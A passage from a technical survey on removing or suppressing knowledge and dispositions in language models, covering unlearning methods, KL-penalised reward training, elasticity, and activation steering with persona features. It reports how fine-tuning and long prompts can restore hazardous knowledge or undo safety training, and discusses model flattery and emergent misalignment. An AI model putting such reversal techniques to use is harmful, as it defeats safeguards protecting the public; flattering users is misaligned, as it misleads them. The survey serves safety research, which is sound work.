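- If the example is clearly harmless, the reserved weights are set to zero while the model processes it, so the other weights learn to work without them.
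- If the label is missing or uncertain, training proceeds as normal.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled material leaks into the other weights by training a 64-million-weight model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target for deletion. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. With filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million unlabelled tokens. The leaked share fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

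In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. They compared gradient masking with two data filters, one that removed only the biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of a model trained on everything. A model unlearned with RMU, the method from the previous section that misdirects activations, needed 50 steps. The model with the looser filter needed 325, and the strictly filtered and gradient-masked models needed 350 each. The gradient-masked model also kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered one.

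Each step in this test used 260,000 biology tokens, so 350 steps used about 92 million. Even the strictly filtered model caught up, because the fine-tuning itself taught it biology. Against this attack, erasure can at most make relearning as slow as learning for the first time.

Selective gradient masking needed 5% to 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance. The models tested were far smaller than commercial ones, and the researchers measured loss on text, which may not show what a model could do with the knowledge. The researchers expect that the method, like filtering, will be weak when the prompt supplies the missing knowledge. One advantage over filtering is that a single training run produces two models, one with the knowledge for trusted users and one without it.

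*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a related approach by Ethan Roland and colleagues called modular pretraining. It builds a network from modules so that developers can control access to the capabilities it learns. Like gradient routing and selective gradient masking, it requires training from scratch.

### Moving knowledge into removable experts

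Jin and colleagues' own method, REX, starts from a finished model, but the model must have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer has many separate blocks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. REX adds eight experts to each layer, copied from existing experts that the router selects more often for hazardous text than for general text. Further training on hazardous text changes only the new experts. Further training on general text changes only the old experts, and the new ones are turned off while the model processes it. Extra terms in the loss train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. The developer then removes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

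Jin and colleagues tested how well the removal lasts by fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions, with life-science material taken out. These are the results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Model | Hazardous biology (WMDP) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| New experts removed | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| New experts removed, then RMU | 32.4 | 77.2 |
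| The same model after fine-tuning | 63.0 | 79.4 |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts put back, then removed again | 42.8 | 78.7 |
| RMU alone, after fine-tuning | 78.3 | 82.0 |

The result that Jin and colleagues emphasise, 42.8%, applies to a developer who still has the new experts and fine-tunes the full model before releasing the reduced version. Someone who downloads the reduced version can only fine-tune that, which brings its score to 63.0%, nearly the same as after removing the experts without RMU. The two scores also nearly matched on a second model, Intern-S2, at 64.3% and 64.6%. In both models, fine-tuning probably undid the RMU step but not the removal of the experts. On a third model, Gemma 4, the fine-tuned score stayed well below the score for removal alone. The fine-tuning data contained no hazardous biology, so this was a milder test than a deliberate relearning attack.

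REX also removed neighbouring knowledge. On Intern-S2, the reduced model scored 68.2% on the biology and health subjects in MMLU, compared with 85.8% for a model that had only the RMU step. On all other subjects, the two models scored 83.2% and 84.2%.

### Distilling into fresh weights

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first used it to show that perfect behaviour does not guarantee erasure. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained two students, the bilingual model and a randomly initialised one, to match the oracle's outputs. Both matched it almost perfectly. When the researchers then fine-tuned the students on Korean, the first relearned it quickly, while the second took about as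 long as the oracle. The same happened when the knowledge to be removed was multiplication and division.

A developer normally has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues instead took a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning and distilled it into a student with random initial weights. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, which no longer display the unwanted ability, so it does not acquire whatever knowledge remains in the teacher's weights. In relearning attacks of 500 steps at several learning rates, the students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as models trained on filtered data.

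How much protection distillation gives depends on how well the teacher has unlearned. In the arithmetic test, a teacher unlearned with RMU still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, and only 62% of addition and subtraction problems. A teacher trained instead to be as uncertain as possible on forget-set questions got 1.3% and 80%. Distilling from the RMU teacher gave less protection than distilling from this one.

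Distilling into random weights costs about as much as pretraining. To save computing power, Lee and colleagues damaged the suppressed model's weights without replacing them completely:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ is the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise, β is the scale of the noise, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to discard. The damaged model then learns from the suppressed one until it has recovered at least 95% of its performance on the retain set or has gone through the training data once. A higher α makes the model more resistant to relearning but takes more compute. At the strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% as much compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

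Those results come from small models that the team trained itself. On Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about two billion weights, distillation with α at 0.25 and no noise slowed the relearning of WMDP knowledge but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88%. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled for too short a time, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

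*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) connects an unlearned model's resistance to relearning with how its weights relate to the original model's weights. The researchers studied image classifiers that had to forget particular training images. Unlearning reduced accuracy on those images to about 50%, but fine-tuning on the retained images alone brought it back to nearly 100%. A classifier retrained from scratch without the forgotten images stayed at 50%.

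The distance between an unlearned classifier's weights and the original ones predicted how well it would resist reversal. So did linear mode connectivity, which concerns whether the network keeps working well at every point on a straight line between the two sets of weights. The researchers used these findings to design regularisation methods, which add terms to the training loss to favour certain weights, and report better resistance than with earlier methods. The finding about distance would help explain why distillation works, since raising α also moves the weights further from where they started. But forgetting single images in a classifier is a much simpler task than removing a subject from a language model.

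### JensUn

JensUn, introduced by Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, keeps the usual forget set and retain set but changes the loss. On the forget set, it trains the model to answer "No idea". On the retain set, it trains the model to keep its original output probabilities. In both cases, the loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities P and the desired ones Q:

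JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It has no upper limit, so a few very unlikely tokens can dominate training. The Jensen-Shannon divergence prevents this because it has an upper limit.

The two losses also differ in the size of their initial gradients. Let q be the probability the model gives to the next token of "No idea". The size of the gradient with respect to the scores from which the model computes its probabilities is 2(1 − q) for KL and q(1 − q) · log((1 + q)/q) for the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If q is 0.001, these are about 2 and 0.007. The retain-set gradient starts at zero because the model has not yet changed. With KL, large changes therefore happen before the retain set can counteract them, and in Singh and colleagues' tests the model never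 fully recovered. With the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the two gradients grow together.

For their main test, Singh and colleagues wrote 100 forget-set questions about five historical topics, such as the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on all 15 rewordings of its question, with and without other questions in the prompt. By this measure, JensUn reduced Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 76% to 0%. Accuracy on the retain set fell from 60.1% to 56.0%, and another model rated its general answers almost as good as before.

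The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned models on either unrelated text or the retain set. The table gives the percentage of forget-set questions that the models could answer:

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After unrelated text | After the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, 400 steps | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| RMU, 400 steps | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0 | 3 | 23 |
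| JensUn, 400 steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |

JensUn needed the longer training to resist fine-tuning on the retain set. In a harder test, similar to Deeb and Roger's, the researchers retrained the model on the forget-set questions for two topics and tested it on the other three. Accuracy on those three topics was 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000.

JensUn removed more neighbouring knowledge on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. Forgetting ten people reduced a model's accuracy on questions about them from 78.6% to 6.1%, but its accuracy on related questions it should still have been able to answer also fell, from 60.8% to 42.4%. When the researchers doubled the number of people to forget, the model could still answer 16.9% of the questions about them.

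Despite these results, the facts may still be in the weights. JensUn trains the model to give a refusal, which can be hard to undo even if the model retains the fact. Xiang and colleagues' models had also learned to say "I don't know", and they retained much of the knowledge.

### Restricting the change to part of the network

In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) try to limit the damage by finding the parts of a network that a hazardous capability depends on. Their method, LOCUS, uses pairs of prompts on the same topic, one hazardous and one harmless. It swaps the activations of one component at a time between the two prompts and measures how much this changes the model's ability to answer. In the components with the largest effect, it finds the directions along which the paired activations differ. It removes only the part of those directions that the model does not also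 use for general text, then continues unlearning in a small set of selected weights.

On Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on the biology, cybersecurity and chemistry questions in WMDP fell from 62.1% to 38.9%, while the model kept 95.8% of its general performance. Gradient ascent across the whole network reached about the same accuracy but kept only 87.4%. However, 38.9% is still well above the 25% expected from guessing. The most important fifth of the components accounted for about 58% of the measured effect, and the rest was spread across the network. Changing 5% of the weights instead of 1% lowered WMDP accuracy by only another 2.4 points but reduced the share of general performance kept from 96.1% to 91.8%.

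Das and Roy tried to recover the capability by steering, by relearning and by fine-tuning a small set of added weights. LOCUS slowed recovery in every case, but strong enough fine-tuning still partly restored the capability.

### Removing the facts that support the target

A model can also recover a fact by inferring it from others. If a model forgets that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but still knows that both are children of Arthur and Molly, it can work out the forgotten fact. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines deep unlearning as the loss of both the target fact and every chain of facts that supports it. The paper measures a chain's strength by the fact in which the model is least confident, so the model must lose confidence in at least one fact in each chain.

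Their method, DUMIC, first searches for these chains. It prompts the model with questions about the people or things in the target fact, then about those mentioned in the answers, and so on. Some chains pass through names that the answers left out, so it also decodes names from the model's inner layers. A language model then checks whether each chain supports the target, and the method keeps only chains whose facts the original model has learned. The search takes about 80 seconds per target.

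Finally, DUMIC chooses which facts to remove. It weights each supporting fact by the model's confidence in it, then looks for the set with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain, called a minimum cut. Suppose the model believes that Arthur is the father of Ron (confidence 0.9) and Ginny (0.7), and that Molly is the mother of Ron (0.8) and Ginny (0.6). Two chains then imply that Ron and Ginny are siblings, one through each parent. The minimum cut removes both facts about Ginny, with a total weight of 1.3. This would make the sibling relation hard to infer, but the model would also no longer know who Ginny's parents are.

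Purely as an illustration, each chain is like a kernel in kernel contraction, and the cut is like an incision function. DUMIC chooses which beliefs to cut by minimising total confidence, a choice that kernel contraction does not specify.

Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on facts from the Harry Potter novels in two models with about 30 billion weights. They report that it made the models forget more deeply than removing the target fact alone did, and damaged them less than removing every supporting fact did. DUMIC makes a fact harder to infer, but it can only cut the chains of inference it finds. It passes the facts it selects to an existing unlearning algorithm, so resistance to relearning still depends on that algorithm.

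### Whether a value can be marked out in data

All these methods need someone to specify what to erase as a set of documents, questions or facts. Absorption and distillation need fewer labels, but they still need some. Hazardous biology suits these methods because it consists of fairly precise facts that appear in a small share of documents.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering pretraining data works less well for values than for precise knowledge. They discuss two 2025 studies, by Pratyush Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack with prompts than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from the first study, filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning either. They speculate that a tendency such as toxicity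 needs no precise knowledge, so a model can develop it without the documents a filter would remove.

Cloud and colleagues showed that gradient routing can sometimes isolate a tendency in one part of a network. They trained an agent to move around a small grid, where it should reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. Only some of its visits to either one were observed, meaning that they were labelled with which one it had reached. The agent could tell in advance when it would be observed. Ordinary reward training taught it to avoid the ghost when observed and seek it out when unobserved. With gradient routing, labelled visits to the diamond trained one part of the network and labelled visits to the ghost trained another. Using only the diamond part, the agent headed for the diamond even when unobserved. With 5% of squares under observation, it did about as well as the other methods did with six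 times as many.

In this experiment, every label showed clearly which of the two tendencies the agent had followed. Flattery is harder to label because agreeing with a user is correct when the user is right. Even clear examples would identify only the behaviour, and the weights that produce it may also support other behaviours, as Shapira and colleagues found with deference to users.

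## How fine-tuning shifts weight among behaviours a model already has

It is hard to identify which documents to delete to remove a tendency such as flattery, but a developer can score responses and train the model to produce fewer flattering ones. A common form of this training rewards some responses more than others and adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best possible result only reweights the original model's responses, multiplying the probability of each by a factor that depends on its reward.

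### The optimum of reward training with a KL penalty

For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives response y, and let r(y) be the reward for that response. The developer looks for new probabilities π that maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the original model, and the positive number β sets the price of moving away from it. Without the penalty, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, the best model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response or responses and would lose the variety of ordinary language. With the penalty, the optimum is

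π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves this using only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. Taking logarithms in the formula for π\* and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Substituting this into J cancels π₀ and leaves

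J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum. The proof assumes that the original model gives every response a nonzero probability and that rewards have an upper limit. Control theorists used formulas of this kind years before language model researchers rediscovered them.

Korbak and colleagues read the result as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence. Comparing two responses a and b makes the reading concrete, because Z cancels:

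π\*(a)/π\*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Training multiplies the old odds by a number that depends only on the reward gap and β. If the rewards are finite, that number is above zero, so any response that was possible before training remains possible. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) analyses the case where valid outputs earn 1 and invalid ones earn 0. Every β above zero leaves some probability on invalid outputs. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the original model restricted to its valid outputs, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

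A developer who needs a behaviour to have exactly zero probability has to use a filter instead. In Korbak and colleagues' example, a dialogue system that must never curse can discard any response containing a curse word and generate another, without changing the model's weights.

### A worked example

Suppose a model flatters the user in 20% of its responses to some kind of prompt. Every flattering response earns a reward 5 lower than the alternative, and β is 1. The odds of flattery start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Training multiplies them by exp(−5), about 0.0067, which reduces the odds to about 0.0017 and the probability to about 0.17%.

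Suppose the user pastes in a long conversation full of praise, and this multiplies the odds of flattery by 1,000. The new odds are about 1.7, so the model flatters in about 63% of its responses. Halving β to 0.5 changes the training factor to exp(−10), and the model then flatters in about 1% of its responses in the same context.

| | Ordinary prompt | Context that favours flattery 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
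| Before training | 20% | 99.6% |
| After training, β = 1 | 0.17% | 63% |
| After training, β = 0.5 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

Doubling the reward gap would have had the same effect as halving β, since only their ratio matters. A developer can also choose a target rate and calculate β from it. To reduce flattery from 20% to 0.1%, the log odds have to fall by about 5.5, which requires a β of about 0.9 when the reward gap is 5. Dymetman recommends choosing a target rate because β is hard to interpret by itself.

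The right-hand column assumes that training shifts the odds by the same factor in the unusual context as in the ordinary one. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so at the optimum the factor is the same if training included such contexts and the reward gap was the same there. If training did not include them, the shift depends on how the network generalises and may be much smaller.

In the β = 1 case, the log-odds of flattery fall by 5, from −1.4 to −6.4, so a context favouring flattery by about 600 to 1 would make the two kinds of response equally likely. This ratio is similar to the firmness n in a ranking function, which measures how much contrary evidence would undo a correction. Both kinds of change also preserve the order within each group. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives the probabilistic version, in which responses with equal rewards keep their original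 proportions.

The analogy is only an illustration, and it fails in two ways. First, conditionalisation brings a belief to firmness n whatever its starting point, whereas reward training adds a fixed shift to the starting log-odds. The training that reduced the first model's rate of flattery to 0.17% would leave a model that flattered 99% of the time still flattering about 40% of the time. Second, the probability of a group of situations is the sum of its members' probabilities, whereas its rank is that of its most plausible member. Flattery can therefore be likely overall even if each of a thousand different flattering responses is unlikely.

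### Where real training departs from the optimum

Korbak and colleagues note that there may be no setting of the model's weights that produces the optimal probabilities, in which case training finds only an approximation. The reward is also only an estimate of what people want, usually produced by a second model trained on human judgements, and the exponential magnifies that model's mistakes. If it wrongly scores a flattering answer 5 points above an honest one, training at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the flattering answer over the honest one by about 148.

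A very small β can also do harm. Dymetman compares two imperfect models in a toy case with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One model produces valid outputs 93% of the time, in nearly the same proportions as the original model. The other produces valid outputs 98% of the time but gives the same one 88% of the time. Once β falls below about 0.06, the objective favours the second model. If the network cannot represent the ideal result, lowering β further to eliminate a bad behaviour can make the model repeat a few safe answers.

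Some recent training recipes drop the KL penalty, so the formula no longer applies to them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training in which the checker that assigns rewards sometimes makes mistakes. Without a penalty, the share of bad outputs goes to zero or one. With any positive penalty weight β, the share settles in between, though it may be very close to one if β is tiny.

Supervised fine-tuning on example answers has a different optimum. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study a simplified model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one. Let w be the weight on the old behaviour. If the two never produce the same output and the training data contain only the new one, the part of the loss that depends on w is

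log(1/(1 − w))

The loss is lowest when the old behaviour's weight w is 0, so training keeps shrinking w towards zero, even if the model represents both behaviours perfectly. If a fraction λ of the examples shows the old behaviour, the optimal w is λ instead.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan distinguish this loss of weight from drift, in which the old behaviour itself changes. In their simplified model, the weight can reach zero while the component that produces the old behaviour stays intact. Researchers have to look inside a real network or retrain the network to find out what happens to the component there.

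### The wrapper experiments

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied fine-tuning in small models whose skills they knew exactly. In one experiment, they trained a model to count the letters a, b and c in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only b. In some runs, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting a, as before, and adding one. Such a model would still rely on its old skill, though it would seem to have swapped it for a new one.

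Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. They looked for it by searching for the neurons whose removal most improved the model's counting of a's. When fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons brought back much of the old skill and damaged the new one. A simple classifier trained on the activations could also still recover the number of a's, although the model no longer output it.

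The researchers then studied models that wrote short children's stories and had learned to include certain features on request, such as a plot twist. They fine-tuned these models in three ways to stop writing twists, then retrained them to write twists again and compared them with a control model that had never been trained on twists. The most informative comparison is between the control and the model whose fine-tuning data included randomised examples, because both wrote twists at the same rate before retraining.

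| Retraining steps | Stories with a twist, after fine-tuning against twists | Stories with a twist, control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

After 30 steps of retraining, the model that had once been able to write twists was well ahead of the control, which had caught up by step 3,000. Leaving twists out of the fine-tuning data worked worse, since 44% of that model's stories still had a twist before any retraining. The percentages come from an automatic classifier and fluctuate (in one run, from 88% to 50% to 75%), so small differences mean little.

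Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. But their models were tiny, and they fine-tuned only at learning rates well below those of pretraining. Even at a tenth of the pretraining rate, the classifier sometimes detected less of the old skill than at a hundredth, and the network sometimes changed which letters it attended to. They also studied capabilities such as counting and plotting, and dispositions may be stored differently.

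### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, studied larger models and behaviour closer to values. They propose that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they had after pretraining. They treat a model as compressing its training data, and argue that when it is trained on a little new data, its compression of each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. Pretraining data vastly outnumber the examples used to shape behaviour, so the shaped behaviour degrades first. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more.

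The theorem describes a model trained on all the data together, whereas developers train in stages. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues call the main theoretical limitation of their work. The argument therefore has to rely mostly on the experiments.

They first tested for resistance, a tendency to stay near the original behaviour. They saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and collected responses from each. Then they trained earlier versions on the responses of later ones, and later versions on the responses of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier responses produced a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. The widest gap was between losses of 0.2268 and 0.3229, and the narrowest was a negligible one between 0.1719 and 0.1721. This evidence is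 indirect, because the two losses come from different texts, and the earlier versions' responses may have been easier to predict.

The second test was for rebound. The researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour (positive film reviews in one task, safe answers in another), then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more good examples behaved better initially, but deteriorated faster and ended up worse after the reverse training. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models nearing their pretrained behaviour.

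Rebound was stronger in larger models, across versions of Qwen with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. It was also stronger after more pretraining, across versions of TinyLlama trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. If these trends continue, large models would be harder to correct this way, but the models tested were much smaller than today's leading systems. The team also didn't check for elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment because of the cost.

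### Later tests of both ideas

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated the rebound experiment on newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Models trained to answer safely quickly became unsafe again when fine-tuned on unsafe answers, however long the safety training had lasted. Models trained to misbehave also soon improved when fine-tuned on harmless answers, so elasticity is not specific to good behaviour.

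They also offer an explanation of what makes rebound stronger. In a simplified version of their theory, let p be the probability that the model's response is aligned. Let A be the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens, given that the response will be aligned, and let B be the same sum for responses that will not be. The force that pulls the model back is

−pA + (1 − p)B

A negative value lowers p. A is 1 if the model always expresses safe answers in the same words, and 0.1 if it spreads them evenly over ten tokens. Varied safe answers should therefore weaken the pull away from safety. To test this, the team trained models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to answers in many styles. During later training, the models trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster from the same starting level, even when that training used ordinary instructions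 unrelated to safety. The team could not measure the forces in models of this size, so the results are consistent with the theory but do not confirm its mechanism.

Elasticity alone does not explain one finding by Huang and colleagues. They trained models towards a behaviour, trained them back until they scored about the same as at the start, and then trained them towards the behaviour again. The longer the first stage had been, the faster the models relearned the behaviour in the third. If the models had only returned to their pretrained state, the length of the first stage should have made no difference. Fine-tuning can evidently leave traces of its own that a behavioural test misses, whether the behaviour is good or bad.

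Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, studied which training examples push a safety-trained model back towards its pretrained behaviour. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen by how much each would change the weights. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest effect on the weights, but only to 5.8% after training on those with a moderate effect. Training on the largest-effect examples also left the model closer to its pretrained version and further from its safety-trained one.

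This fits elasticity, but much of the damage may have come from a mismatch in format, because many of the troublesome examples had very short answers and the models normally gave long ones. The researchers also checked whether these examples pushed the weights back towards their pretrained values. They found only modest correlations, in different parts of the network for each model.

The strongest qualification of the wrapper account comes from Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other half. They could still interpret those rules when they appeared in a prompt, as the wrapper account predicts, but they lost that ability too after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

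The time needed to suppress the behaviour was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time needed to lose the internal representation was inversely proportional to the square of that rate. With a learning rate ten times lower, suppression takes ten times as many steps and loss of the representation takes a hundred times as many. One would expect this if a steady push suppresses the behaviour while random variation between batches of training data slowly wears away the representation. The difference may also explain why Jain and colleagues found more of the old skills intact at low learning rates.

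Luo and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100, but it recovered French immediately if French text returned to the training data before about step 100. After that, it relearned French much more slowly. The evidence from existing models was weaker, since two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder showed a similar pattern only in some cases.

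Long fine-tuning can therefore erode content that brief fine-tuning only suppresses, but it does not target that content and may also erode other unused abilities. In the grammar models, a penalty that kept the weights near their original values delayed this erosion and could prevent it. The KL penalty acts on output probabilities rather than weights, so this result does not show that KL-penalised training preserves content in the same way.

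*Representational Inertia* (2026) also supports the view that typical fine-tuning leaves a lot of the original model in place. It reports that feeding the original model's activations into a middle layer of the fine-tuned model can reverse the trained behaviour, even though the later, fine-tuned layers still produce the response.

### The objection that reweighting is only suppression

Critics of reweighting can point out that the optimum never reaches zero, that brief retraining brings old behaviour back, and that the network may still contain everything that produced it. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves that, within its framework, if a model has any nonzero probability of showing a behaviour, some prompt can trigger it, and longer prompts can make it more likely. The paper concludes that training which weakens a behaviour without removing it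 is not safe against people who search for such prompts.

Suppose training had cut the odds of flattery to one in a trillion. If each sentence of a prompt doubled those odds, 40 sentences would make flattery about as likely as not, because the shift from training is fixed while the effect of the prompt grows with every sentence.

However, a probability above zero makes a behaviour available only in a very weak sense. Language models usually give some probability to every token, and therefore to almost any text, including text that nobody will ever see them produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small. The theorem also doesn't imply that sentences which double the odds are easy to find, or that they keep working one after another. The practical question is whether fine-tuning shifts the odds more than any context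 the model is likely to meet would.

A developer who can estimate that push can calculate how far training must lower the odds of flattery. Suppose the strongest realistic context multiplies those odds by a million, and the developer wants flattery in no more than one response in a million even then. If the model starts at 20%, training has to lower the log-odds by about 26, roughly five times the shift in the example with β = 1. Such a large shift may reduce the variety of the model's responses, for the reasons Dymetman gives, and it protects only in contexts to which the training generalises. It may also be unnecessary, because the correction was not meant to protect users who write 40 sentences to extract a compliment.

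A larger shift in the odds is a poor defence against an attacker who has the weights, because the attacker can train the model in the opposite direction. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, a few hundred examples undid much of the earlier training. Most unlearning methods share this weakness.

The reply therefore works best for a disposition whose harm occurs in ordinary use, in a model whose weights stay with the developer. Even then, a correction could weaken without an adversary's involvement. Bach and colleagues' models lost some of their safety after training on harmless examples, and the developer's own updates could have the same effect. Developers who rely on reweighting have to measure the behaviour again after each round of training, both in ordinary contexts and in ones that favour it, and repeat the correction if it has weakened.

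## Steering a model's activations towards or away from a trait

Unlike fine-tuning, steering usually acts only while the model runs, so a developer can strengthen it, weaken it or switch it off between answers. To steer a trait such as flattery or malice, researchers first need a direction in the activations that corresponds to it.

### Finding a direction

The simplest method is to subtract one average from another, as in the earlier flattery example. If h is the list of activations at one layer for one token, the direction is

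d = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) built a misalignment direction from misaligned and aligned answers by fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B. They built a second direction from the original model's responses when system prompts told it to be evil or ethical. The cosine between the two directions was 0.35 to 0.55, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A direction for "misalignment" therefore depends partly on which responses are averaged to build it.

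A sparse autoencoder finds many directions at once, without anyone naming a trait first. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximately rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …, with nearly all of the a's equal to 0

Each direction is called a feature, and the value *a* measures how active that feature is. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

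### Subtracting a direction and projecting it out

To steer with a direction d, researchers change the activations to

h′ = h + αd

A positive α adds the trait and a negative α subtracts it. The change is the same size whatever h was. Projecting out removes however much of the direction h contains. With u = d/‖d‖, the direction scaled to length 1, the formula is

h′ = h − (h · u)u

We can call the dot product h · u the activation's score on the trait. Projection always sets this score to 0.

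Suppose a model's activation at each token is a pair of numbers and the flattery direction is u = (0.6, 0.8). Activation A is (5, 5), so its score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Activation B is (2, 1), so its score is 2.

| | Original | Score | After subtracting 4u | Score | After projecting out u | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 5) | 7 | (2.6, 1.8) | 3 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| B | (2, 1) | 2 | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

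Subtraction lowers both scores by 4, so they still differ by 5. If the later layers produce flattery whenever the score is above 4, A no longer leads to flattery, but a prompt that originally scored 9 still would. In this sense, subtraction reweights the trait. It can also overshoot, as with B, whose score is now negative. Projection makes A and B identical, so the later layers can't distinguish them, and no prompt can raise the score.

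Adding 4u back reverses the subtraction exactly, but nothing can recover A and B from their shared projection. As an illustration, subtraction resembles conditionalising a ranking function with a finite firmness, and projection resembles marginalisation, which merges situations. But projecting out a direction while the model runs is still only suppression. Xiang and colleagues showed that steering can also bring back facts that unlearning had suppressed.

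### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues, the OpenAI team that caused emergent misalignment by fine-tuning a model on bad car advice, looked for its source using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ranked the features by how much more active they became after fine-tuning on bad advice, then steered the model with each of the top 1,000. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly.

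The strongest feature was one the team named "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responds to role-play jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards by having it play a character. Adding this feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The team used the strongest steering that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

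Several of the other nine features represent sarcasm or satire, and they affect behaviour differently. The toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. No single feature produced the same pattern of bad behaviour as any of the fine-tuned models.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters during pretraining, some of them malicious. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice makes that character more active and brings out its other habits. On this account, emergent misalignment is a kind of reweighting. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

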